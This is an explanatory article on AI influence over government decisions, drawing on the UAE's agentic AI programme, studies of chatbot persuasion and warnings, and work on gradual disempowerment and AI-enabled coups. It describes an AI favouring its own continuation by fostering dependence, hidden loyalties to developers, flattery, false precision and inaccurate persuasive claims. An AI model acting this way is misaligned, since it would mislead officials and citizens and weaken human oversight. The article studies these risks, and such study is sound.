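# Safeguards against the influence of a future general AI on major decisions: public awareness, accountability and limits on its role

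## What it means for an AI to influence major decisions

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Such a system could draft a law, estimate its cost, anticipate the objections and write the minister's speech, all at least as well as the staff who do that work now. Researchers and governments have therefore begun to ask how far an AI could shape a society's most important decisions, and what might limit its influence. Their proposals include public warnings, legal duties for officials and AI companies, and a rule that only a person may make certain decisions.

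Definitions of AGI vary. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) start from a system that meets or exceeds humans on all decision-making tasks, but then use a lower standard, a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental work. Even the lower standard is high for a government. A minister whose AI adviser outperforms nine in ten specialists in every department will often struggle to find grounds for overruling it.

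### Authority and influence

A major decision binds many people and is hard to undo. Examples include laws, national budgets, court rulings with wide effect, and acts of war. Renewing one passport is not a major decision, but a government's choice to hand all its passport renewals to a machine may well be one.

Formal authority is the legal power to make a major decision. Influence is any effect on what people decide, with or without that power. Suppose a finance minister asks an AI for the best way to close a budget deficit. The AI works through forty options and sends the minister one page on the best three, with a forecast for each and a recommendation. The minister reads the page and signs. Legally, the minister made the decision and the AI had no authority. But the AI influenced the decision by ruling out thirty-seven options before the minister saw them and by writing the forecasts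 the minister used to compare the other three.

Human advisers have always had this kind of influence, and nobody thinks ministers should do without advice. But good advice does not always influence decisions. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation of a fraud-detection model in a tax department. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. An AI's influence on a government depends on how the government organises its work as well as on how capable the AI is. A state that redesigns its procedures around AI increases the AI's influence even if the model stays the same.

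### Whose ends the influence serves

The finance minister's page might recommend a bad option for several reasons. Training may have given the AI a goal of its own that nobody chose, such as keeping itself in operation, and it may then favour budgets that make the ministry more dependent on it. The AI may instead be serving its developer or owner, who has instructed it to favour a certain contractor or political party. The effect may also be unintended. If the model picked up a slant from its training data and every ministry consults it, policy may drift in a direction that no one wanted. Taken far enough, this drift becomes gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over institutions as AI replaces people in them.

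The minister cannot tell these causes apart by reading the page, because the wording could be identical in each case, but the remedies differ considerably. A court can fine a company for planting hidden instructions, but it cannot usefully fine an AI. If the effect arose by accident, an investigator will find no culprit.

An owner can be a state or a company, and Bullock and colleagues worry about both. In one of their scenarios, AGI gives a government so much capacity for surveillance and control that it becomes a "despotic Leviathan". In the other, private actors with AGI grow so capable that the state loses its legitimacy.

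### The governing machine

Fears about machines influencing major decisions are nearly as old as the computer. In 1948 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, reviewed it in *Le Monde* on 28 December that year and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any machine in the world then deserved to be called a computer, and none in France did.

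Dubarle's article, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), draws on game theory. A machine could gather figures on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of the population, and work out how events would most probably unfold. Governing would then resemble a game with many players and incomplete rules, in which the state that owned the machine was the best-informed player on every front. All the others would have to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, so the state would not need to use force.

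Dubarle did not expect this soon, because people react to each result and their reactions change the rules of the game, so predictions become outdated. He gave the Gallup poll's failure in the 1948 American election as an example. He saw only two conditions that could make the game stable. Either the mass of players remains unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, or people are willing to leave their decisions to a privileged few. The second condition is close to what writers on AI now call deference, which means adopting a recommendation because it comes from the AI, without judging the matter oneself.

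Wiener quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised), but in the terms used above, he worried about the owner. He feared that a person or a bloc would use governing machines to tighten their control over everyone else, or that leaders would govern by techniques so indifferent to human possibility that a machine might have devised them. He did not fear that the machine would rule in its own right, because he thought it far too crude to show anything like human purpose.

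Wiener's reassurance about the machine itself depended on its crudeness, and an AGI is by definition not crude. He partly anticipated this, warning a few pages later that a machine able to learn "will in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have decided, or as they would accept. He also warned that anyone who handed such a machine responsibility for a choice would get that responsibility back in a worse form. He added that bureaus, armies and corporations pose the same problem when they use people as cogs, which is an early description of influence that nobody in particular intends.

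### The United Arab Emirates

By late 2026 the United Arab Emirates had one of the world's boldest programmes for AI in government. In April the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI, which carries out chains of tasks by itself. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Over those two years the government would assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopted the new standards.

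In May the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, describes them largely as aids to existing staff.

In September the programme reached the Cabinet, which approved a Cabinet AI Advisor made up of 32 specialised AI advisers. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, these advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad, recommend a course, and then help ministers follow up on the decision around the clock. At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a separate system for issuing its decisions with the support of agentic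 AI, for continuity and speed. A week later Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who oversees the programme, said that agentic AI should serve "to shape policies and decisions", according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026).

The Advisor has no formal authority. Unlike Albania, the UAE did not give an AI the title of minister. But the Advisor does for a whole cabinet, on every subject, what the one-page brief did for the finance minister.

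Officials insist that humans remain in charge. The April announcement included the principle that "people come first", which establishes whom the programme should benefit but not who makes the decisions. Emirati specialists on a government training programme were more explicit in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), saying that the Advisor would support ministers without replacing their judgement. One of them also called for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability.

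In October the UAE's minister of state for AI, Omar Al Olama, ruled out letting AI agents make any decision that could affect a person's livelihood. According to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026), officials had reviewed all government services and judged that about 70 per cent could use some AI, but that the risk of error was too great in the other 30 per cent. Every agent must connect to a central "control tower" that logs its actions, and both people and other agents audit each agent.

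As Al Olama described it, this rule limits the Advisor's authority but not its influence. The rule does not stop the Advisor from recommending a law that cuts pensions, because a minister would still sign it, even though such a law affects more livelihoods than any clerk could.

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy that kept the 50 per cent target. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes the target as a move to models "supported by" agentic AI and does not mention autonomous decision-making. That may be a retreat or only different drafting. The wording fits the view of one outside observer, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the company Reem Finance. He said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the government could reach 50 per cent if the figure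 meant AI-assisted services, but that questions of trust and accountability still held back full autonomy in complex areas. The softer wording offers limited reassurance, since an AI that only assists can still have a great deal of influence.

### The case for the programme and the case against

Officials argue that AI can make decisions faster, more consistent and better. WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026) reports that Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, set targets in May of a tenfold increase in the speed of complex decisions and a 100 per cent improvement in their accuracy and quality. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that the Advisor will weigh each proposal against national priorities and connect it to relevant past Cabinet decisions. One of the Emirati specialists gave the best argument on quality, which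 is that a transport policy affects the economy, the environment and social life, and an AI can help ministers see links between different departments' work.

The gain in speed is plausible, but the accuracy target is harder to make sense of. If accuracy means the share of decisions that turn out right, a cabinet that is right more than half the time cannot double it, and many policy choices have no agreed answer to score them against. Consistency can also do harm, because an adviser that ties each new decision to the old ones can repeat an old mistake. If all 32 advisers share a bias, every ministry they serve will share it too.

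In a commentary that April, Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh called the UAE's plan to use AI in half of its services reckless. Ramos oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Stojmenova Duh is a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation. They point to harm in countries where governments have already let algorithms decide. A Dutch system wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for debts that were often unlawful. They note that each of these was a single system in a single agency, much narrower in scope than the UAE's plan.

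They see three dangers. An agent's error can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's harms one. Agents act in long sequences, so by the time harm appears, nobody can trace its cause. Citizens end up having to prove their innocence, when the state should have to justify its actions. They also object to judging ministries on speed of adoption, which they call "a vendor's metric".

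Some of this criticism applies more to the April announcement than to the programme as it stood in the autumn. In one of the paper's imagined cases, a single mother loses her childcare benefits after an agent flags her bank activity. Al Olama's rule would prevent an agent from making that decision, if ministries follow it. The control tower's logs address part of the complaint that the causes of decisions get lost, provided somebody reads them. The paper's historical cases also involve far simpler systems than the UAE's agents, and those systems administered benefits, whereas the Advisor helps to make policy. That difference does not obviously favour the UAE, because if officials lost track of a debt calculator, they could more easily lose track of an adviser that produces fluent explanations.

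Ramos and Stojmenova Duh expect accountability to disappear through a series of procurement decisions that quietly push human oversight aside, rather than through an open seizure of power. A rule about which decisions an agent may make does little to prevent this.

### Three families of safeguard

Proposals for keeping such influence in check fall into three families: awareness, accountability and restrictions.

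Awareness measures, such as warnings, labels on AI-written text and school courses, are meant to inform people so that they check an AI's output before believing it. At the same September meeting, the UAE Cabinet approved one such measure, an AI curriculum for all public and private schools that includes lessons on risks and ethics.

Accountability changes incentives by obliging people to explain their conduct to a body that can question, judge and sanction them. An official who signs whatever the system recommends then has something to lose, as does the company that built it. The effect depends on what people must answer for. The UAE's ministers, for example, already answer to their government for how fast they adopt AI, which gives them a reason to rely on it more.

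Restrictions limit what the AI is allowed or able to do, regardless of what people believe about it or stand to lose. A law can require a person to review each recommendation before it takes effect, or it can reserve some decisions for people, as Al Olama's rule does for decisions about livelihoods. Developers can also narrow the system's access to data and tools or withhold some of its capabilities.

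The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses all three kinds of safeguard. It bans a few uses of AI, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and lets regulators fine those who break the rules. It also requires human oversight of the uses it classes as high-risk, which include some in public benefits, policing and the courts. The duties take effect in stages over several years.

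## How an AI could come to shape major decisions

An AI can gain influence over major decisions by five routes: delegation, deference, persuasion, control of what decision-makers see, and dependence. These routes often overlap. For example, a finance minister might defer to an AI's recommendation in a one-page brief when the AI also chose the three options listed there. It still helps to consider each route separately because each involves different people and leaves different evidence.

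### Delegation

Delegation starts when a legislature, minister or agency head chooses to give an AI a task, such as adjusting a fuel subsidy every week. From then on, the AI's adjustments take effect without a person judging each one. A minister may remain the legal decision-maker, but in practice people judge only the overall arrangement, and only when they choose to review it.

Voters have rarely given AI such power themselves. According to *Synthetic political actors*, a study of AI-driven candidates and parties, a campaign built around a chatbot called AI Steve won 179 votes and came last of eight. A Japanese project called AI Mayor won 2,761 votes for governor of Tokyo. Team Mirai did far better, winning 11 seats in Japan's House of Representatives in 2026, but it grew out of a digital-democracy campaign and people hold its seats.

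Officials have strong reasons to delegate to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect states to hand work to AI to keep up with rivals, save money and tighten control. An AI that works as intended does not take bribes, build a power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A government that limits its use of AI to preserve human judgement may therefore fall behind one that does not.

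People can delegate decisions and still keep control. Parliaments, for example, let central banks set interest rates but can repeal the law that gives them that power. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that people lose control when they no longer have a realistic way to reverse the delegation. To keep that ability, they need effective decision rights, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

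A public register of tasks delegated to AI would reveal much of this. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures for the economy, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. But a register would not show whether anyone could still reverse the delegation. To find out, a government would have to return a task to its staff for a while and see how they coped.

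### Deference to advice

An official who defers to an AI still formally makes the decision, but without judging the matter independently. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to turn increasingly to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Deference inside governments is hard to observe because an official's signature looks the same whether or not the official weighed the advice.

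The best usage data come from private life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they hold false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning signs that a conversation could have this effect. A Claude model rated the conversations, and over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

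Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret over a message the AI had drafted. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They regard both figures as lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never return to report it.

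Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on society and culture, but in under 1 per cent of those on software. People seem to hand over their judgement most readily when a question depends on values, as decisions about budgets and wars do. Harm was also more likely to follow when users treated the AI as an authority, with phrases like "you know better than me".

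These findings apply only loosely to a cabinet. A minister has civil servants, colleagues and an opposition, whereas someone asking a chatbot about a marriage may have nobody else to ask. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deference need not harm anyone, and patients defer to good doctors every day. But it should worry a government that, in feedback users chose to submit, conversations with moderate or severe potential earned more thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Such conversations also grew more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not establish why. If officials react as these users did, a ministry that asks its staff whether they like their AI adviser will learn nothing about deference and may be misled.

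A better check would be to have officials write down their own view on a sample of decisions before they see the AI's. If they nearly always switch to the AI's view when the two differ, and cannot explain why, they are deferring to the AI.

### Persuasion of voters and officials

A person persuaded by an AI still judges the matter, but on arguments that the AI supplied. This kind of influence can work without any deference to AI. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a study in which an AI's arguments weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when those people thought they were talking to a human expert.

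In every experiment below, a person chose the position and instructed the model to argue for it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, then rated their agreement again. The persuasion effect is the average shift compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

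The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted people's views by almost 12 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, never added more than 1 point. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

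Those facts were often wrong. Of the 466,769 claims the team checked, 81 per cent were accurate, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it followed the instruction to use information. David Rand, a senior author, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that a model pressed for a million facts eventually runs out of good ones. The researchers estimated that a system tuned in every way for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who started out opposed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. Falsehood itself does not seem to persuade, since a model that the team told to fabricate information did no better.

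Hause Lin and colleagues tested how well chatbots could persuade voters during real election campaigns, in experiments published in *Nature*. Two months before the 2024 American election, they had more than 2,300 people talk with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of traditional campaign adverts, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Before the 2025 national elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), opposition voters moved by about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

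People can warm to a candidate without changing their vote. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland reported a changed voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. The team also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, which voters decide directly. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that the effect there again reached double digits. Most voters presumably held weaker views on psychedelics than on Trump, as they do on most of what governments decide.

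In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that an AI was more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers. It beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose their issues, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by about 7. The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared only when the researchers slowed it to human typing speed and limited it to human message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

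Some experiments found no clear advantage for conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one, whereas the *Science* experiments found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short text. Whether conversation persuades better than a written message remains unresolved, but even if it does, a campaign can show a video to millions of people who would never spend nine minutes discussing immigration with a chatbot.

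The effects also fade. Five to ten months after the 2026 study, the AI's effect on participants had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about a single conversation long before an election, but less so about a minister who decides the same afternoon or talks with the same adviser every day. None of these experiments tested ministers, who know their subjects better than most voters do, but knowledge seems to help only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

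Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people felt it had lied to them, so asking people whether they were misled will not expose misleading persuasion. An investigator would do better to read the AI system's instructions and ask it to argue both sides of a question, to see whether it argues one side worse.

### Control of what decision-makers see

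A ministry receives more documents than its minister can read, so someone has to summarise them. If an AI does this, it chooses which submissions to summarise and which options to develop, and it estimates what each option would cost. The minister is free to choose among the options presented, but the AI has already influenced the decision without having to argue for any of them. If the summary is wrong, even a minister who reasons well from it can make a bad decision.

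*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly achievable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing can fail because of bias, overly coarse data or late indicators. On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far weaker than an AGI can cause the loss. For example, a minister with full authority can lose control if their picture of unemployment is distorted.

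Sharma and colleagues found two faults in Claude's conversations that would be especially harmful in a briefing. The most common source of potential reality distortion was flattery, with the AI confirming what the user already believed. The next most common was false precision, or exact claims about things nobody can know. A minister who favours a tax cut could receive a summary that dwells on the evidence for it and includes a growth forecast to one decimal place. Even if every sentence were true, the summary could still mislead by leaving out evidence against the cut.

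An AI that selects which problems officials see can also change a government's agenda over time. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that systems which rank problems by how much attention they attract will push governments towards visible crises and away from slow ones, until officials only approve what the system puts in front of them. This mechanism is plausible, and newspapers have long had a similar effect. Sahoo's estimate that people would irreversibly lose the capacity to govern within 15 to 20 years deserves much less weight, because it comes from a simulation based on chosen equations and not from evidence about any actual government.

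Of the ways an AI could influence a decision, leaving out options is the hardest for a minister to detect, because the brief doesn't show what is missing. To check for omissions, the ministry would need to keep everything the AI received and every option it dropped. It could then give a sample of this material to a separate team, or to another company's model, and compare their briefs with the AI's. Events eventually test the AI's forecasts, but only for the option the minister chose, so undue pessimism about the options the minister rejected would go undetected.

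### Dependence

An institution can become unable to do its work without an AI, even if no one decides that it should. A finance ministry might let an AI system draft the budget, leave posts vacant because the drafting is quick, and then set earlier deadlines. Eventually the minister can reject any single recommendation but cannot stop using the system, because the budget is due in three weeks and the ministry no longer has staff who can write it. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in skills as soon as they expect a machine to take over the work, so expertise can shrink before the machine is ready.

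As Sharma and colleagues observe, someone who navigates by GPS instead of the stars has lost a skill without losing control of the journey. A ministry can likewise do without long division, but it needs to be able to tell a sound budget from an unsound one. It could find out whether it has lost skills that matter by switching the system off for a month and seeing what it fails to produce. The cost of changing supplier is an indicator that is easier to measure.

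Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with a second kind of dependence, the state's dependence on its people. They start from the claim that a state serves its citizens partly because it needs them. It needs workers to tax, so it has reason to educate them and keep them productive. It needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. It needs officials and judges, who apply the law with some discretion and can soften a cruel rule. Elections express the public's will openly, but these needs put pressure on every government, including dictatorships.

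AI could reduce a government's need for its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, automated forces would not mutiny, and AI systems could draft and interpret the law. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would have less to lose. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and so can be less responsive to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would not solve the problem, because people who live on state payments need the state more than it needs them.

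The comparison with oil offers some support for the argument but does not prove it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. The argument also does not show how far the need must fall before governments change their behaviour. It does explain how the loss could happen without anyone planning it, and why making each AI obedient would not prevent it.

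### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence treat them as passive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, each loss speeds up the next and meets almost no resistance. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Workers displaced by AI may organise better than earlier ones did, since many are skilled professionals. Jedlička expects conflict between people who live off the AI economy and those it has pushed aside, with results that nobody can predict by extrapolating trends.

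He also doubts that the process would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, and their institutions would respond differently. One country might cut most of its civil service while another kept its own.

The point about differences between countries is strong, because a country that keeps its human expertise gives the others something to copy. But countries would still be under pressure to compete, and a careful one may decide that caution puts it at too great a disadvantage. The point about resistance is weaker than it looks. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes succeed when employers need the strikers, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that this need will disappear. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while governments and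 firms still rely on people. Jedlička's account of lock-in supports the same conclusion, because sunk costs and routines make an early choice hard to undo, as with railway gauges, whether or not the choice was a good one.

### Deliberate steering

Each of the five routes can operate by accident, but whoever controls the system can also use it deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to persuasive AI would not prevent this. If every party campaigns with the same few models, the companies that supply them can favor one side by deciding which positions the models will generate arguments for.

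The extreme case is a seizure of power. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) analyse how a small group, or even one person, might take over a state with the help of AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyber offence. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt this, and that established democracies are also at risk. Their starting point is similar to that of *Gradual Disempowerment*: even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse, and AI could remove that reliance. But a coup is intended, and it could happen quickly.

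Forethought's summary of *AI-enabled coups* gives three risk factors. A leader could replace staff with an AI workforce that is loyal only to the leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it appears to serve the government while serving someone else. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI capabilities to themselves.

A secret loyalty bears most directly on ordinary decisions, because it could work through every route described above long before any coup. Exclusive access looks less certain, at least for persuasion, because outsiders can catch up easily. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that anyone can download and added a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial system. The result has no bearing on strategic planning or weapons.

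The coup analysis relies on arguments about AI systems more capable than the experts they would replace, and it gives no example of anyone using AI to carry out a coup. It still recommends acting before one happens, by auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and having governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Waiting for a first example would be unwise, because the leaders of a successful coup could end up in charge of investigating it.

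## Warnings, labels and education for the public

Warnings, labels and courses try to change how people respond to an AI, rather than the AI itself. They mainly address persuasion and deference, because someone who suspects an argument can check it before accepting it. They do much less about options that the AI leaves out of a brief.

### Why a warning might work

In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out the persuasion knowledge model, a theory of how people cope with attempts to persuade them. People learn from experience how advertisers and politicians operate, and once they recognise a tactic they judge the persuader as well as the argument. Older experiments on forewarning similarly found that people who expect a persuasive message start preparing counterarguments before it arrives.

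The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961. It compares resistance to persuasion with immunity, holding that people who meet a weakened form of an argument and practise refuting it are better at resisting the full version later. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, describes a trial in which researchers bought YouTube advertising slots and showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million users, at roughly $0.05 a view. Viewers became better at spotting manipulative content. Komissarov argues that AI education needs the same kind of practice, because students whom a chatbot has fooled are more resistant than those who have only heard that chatbots invent facts. He concedes that nobody has yet tested this for AI.

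The theories differ on how much a simple warning of a sentence or two can do. The persuasion knowledge model implies that it should help if it tells people about a motive they had not considered, whereas Komissarov's reading of inoculation theory implies that it should achieve little.

### Disclosing identity and disclosing intent

Identity disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an AI, and intent disclosure tells them what someone has instructed it to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the two in the last week of July 2026. They had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position. The chatbot followed the most persuasive instructions from the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

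In one experiment, three groups of people talked to a chatbot that had been instructed to defend a position and hide its aim. The first group saw no label, and their support for the position rose by 12.6 points out of 100. The second group saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both marking the content as AI-generated, and their support rose by 13.1 points. For the third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its aim, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

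Of the people who saw the identity label, 97.8 per cent recalled it afterwards, but they learned nothing new from it. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99 per cent already knew that they were talking to an AI. People learned more from the intent disclosure, and they responded by arguing back more and rating the chatbot about 5 points colder.

The intent card combined the purpose, the method and the order to conceal, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The admission of concealment alone may have put people off, and few real campaigns would volunteer it.

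Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning can work without describing the particular chatbot. They told people that AI models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each participant's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle.

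Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48.1 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in absolute terms, the reduction was modest, at about 2 points on the 100-point scale. Some participants in the Grok experiment also learned which side the AI would argue, but this made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by less than 1 point out of 100, which could be due to chance.

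Both teams' results fit the persuasion knowledge model. Learning that an AI may have a motive helps people, even if they are not told what the motive is. A government or a school can also give a general warning without the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot, which intent disclosure would require.

### People who know and follow anyway

Other experiments give less reason for confidence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. They asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot had been instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some people saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI. A second version added that it might agree with them even when they were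 wrong, and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The two stronger banners slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their sense that it was objective. No banner reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The estimates don't rule out a small benefit, but people clearly became more sceptical of the chatbot than of its judgement of them.

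A similar gap appeared in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 per cent picked a sponsored book. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored titles, 61.2 per cent did. When the researchers warned chatbot users beforehand and labelled each promoted book "Sponsored", 55.5 per cent still picked one, a drop that could be due to chance.

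*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) hints at the same pattern for a chatbot that secretly adapted to people's physiological signals. People rated the chatbot as less persuasive once they learned of the sensing, but the direction of their attitude change did not shift in the same way. This evidence is weak because the disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the order of events could explain the drop in ratings.

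### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that a label must tell people something they do not already know to work. That would explain why both "this is AI" labels failed, but not why the explicit warning about flattery failed too.

Whether the AI agrees with the user may matter more. A political chatbot usually argues against something the person believes, so a person who has been warned can fall back on that belief, whereas a flattering chatbot agrees with the person and leaves them nothing to argue against. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling their labels did not reduce. They also suggest that people readily accept that others fall for flattery but doubt that they do themselves. Readers choosing a book may also have had no strong preference to fall back on. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that disclosing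 intent helped opponents of a policy more than its supporters, which is a reason for caution about this explanation.

The studies also measured different things, which may explain part of the difference. The political experiments relied mostly on people's reports of their own views, and participants who have just read a warning may guess the desired result and report less change. Salvi and colleagues recorded participants' choice of a real book, and their warning had little effect. Orchinik and Rand did include a decision about where to donate $100, but it was one of five items in a combined score.

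The flattery result is the most worrying for governments. The minister described earlier, whose AI summary favours a tax cut the minister already wants, is more like the person with a quarrel than the voter a chatbot is trying to convert. An on-screen notice that the AI tends to agree with its user may lower the minister's opinion of the AI without changing the minister's support for the tax cut.

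### Teaching people how AI works

Education could teach people more than a warning does. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose between responses to earn a reward. They also compose persuasive messages and see how a model can use emotional appeals. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to extract money for no stated cause, or recommended a hotel.

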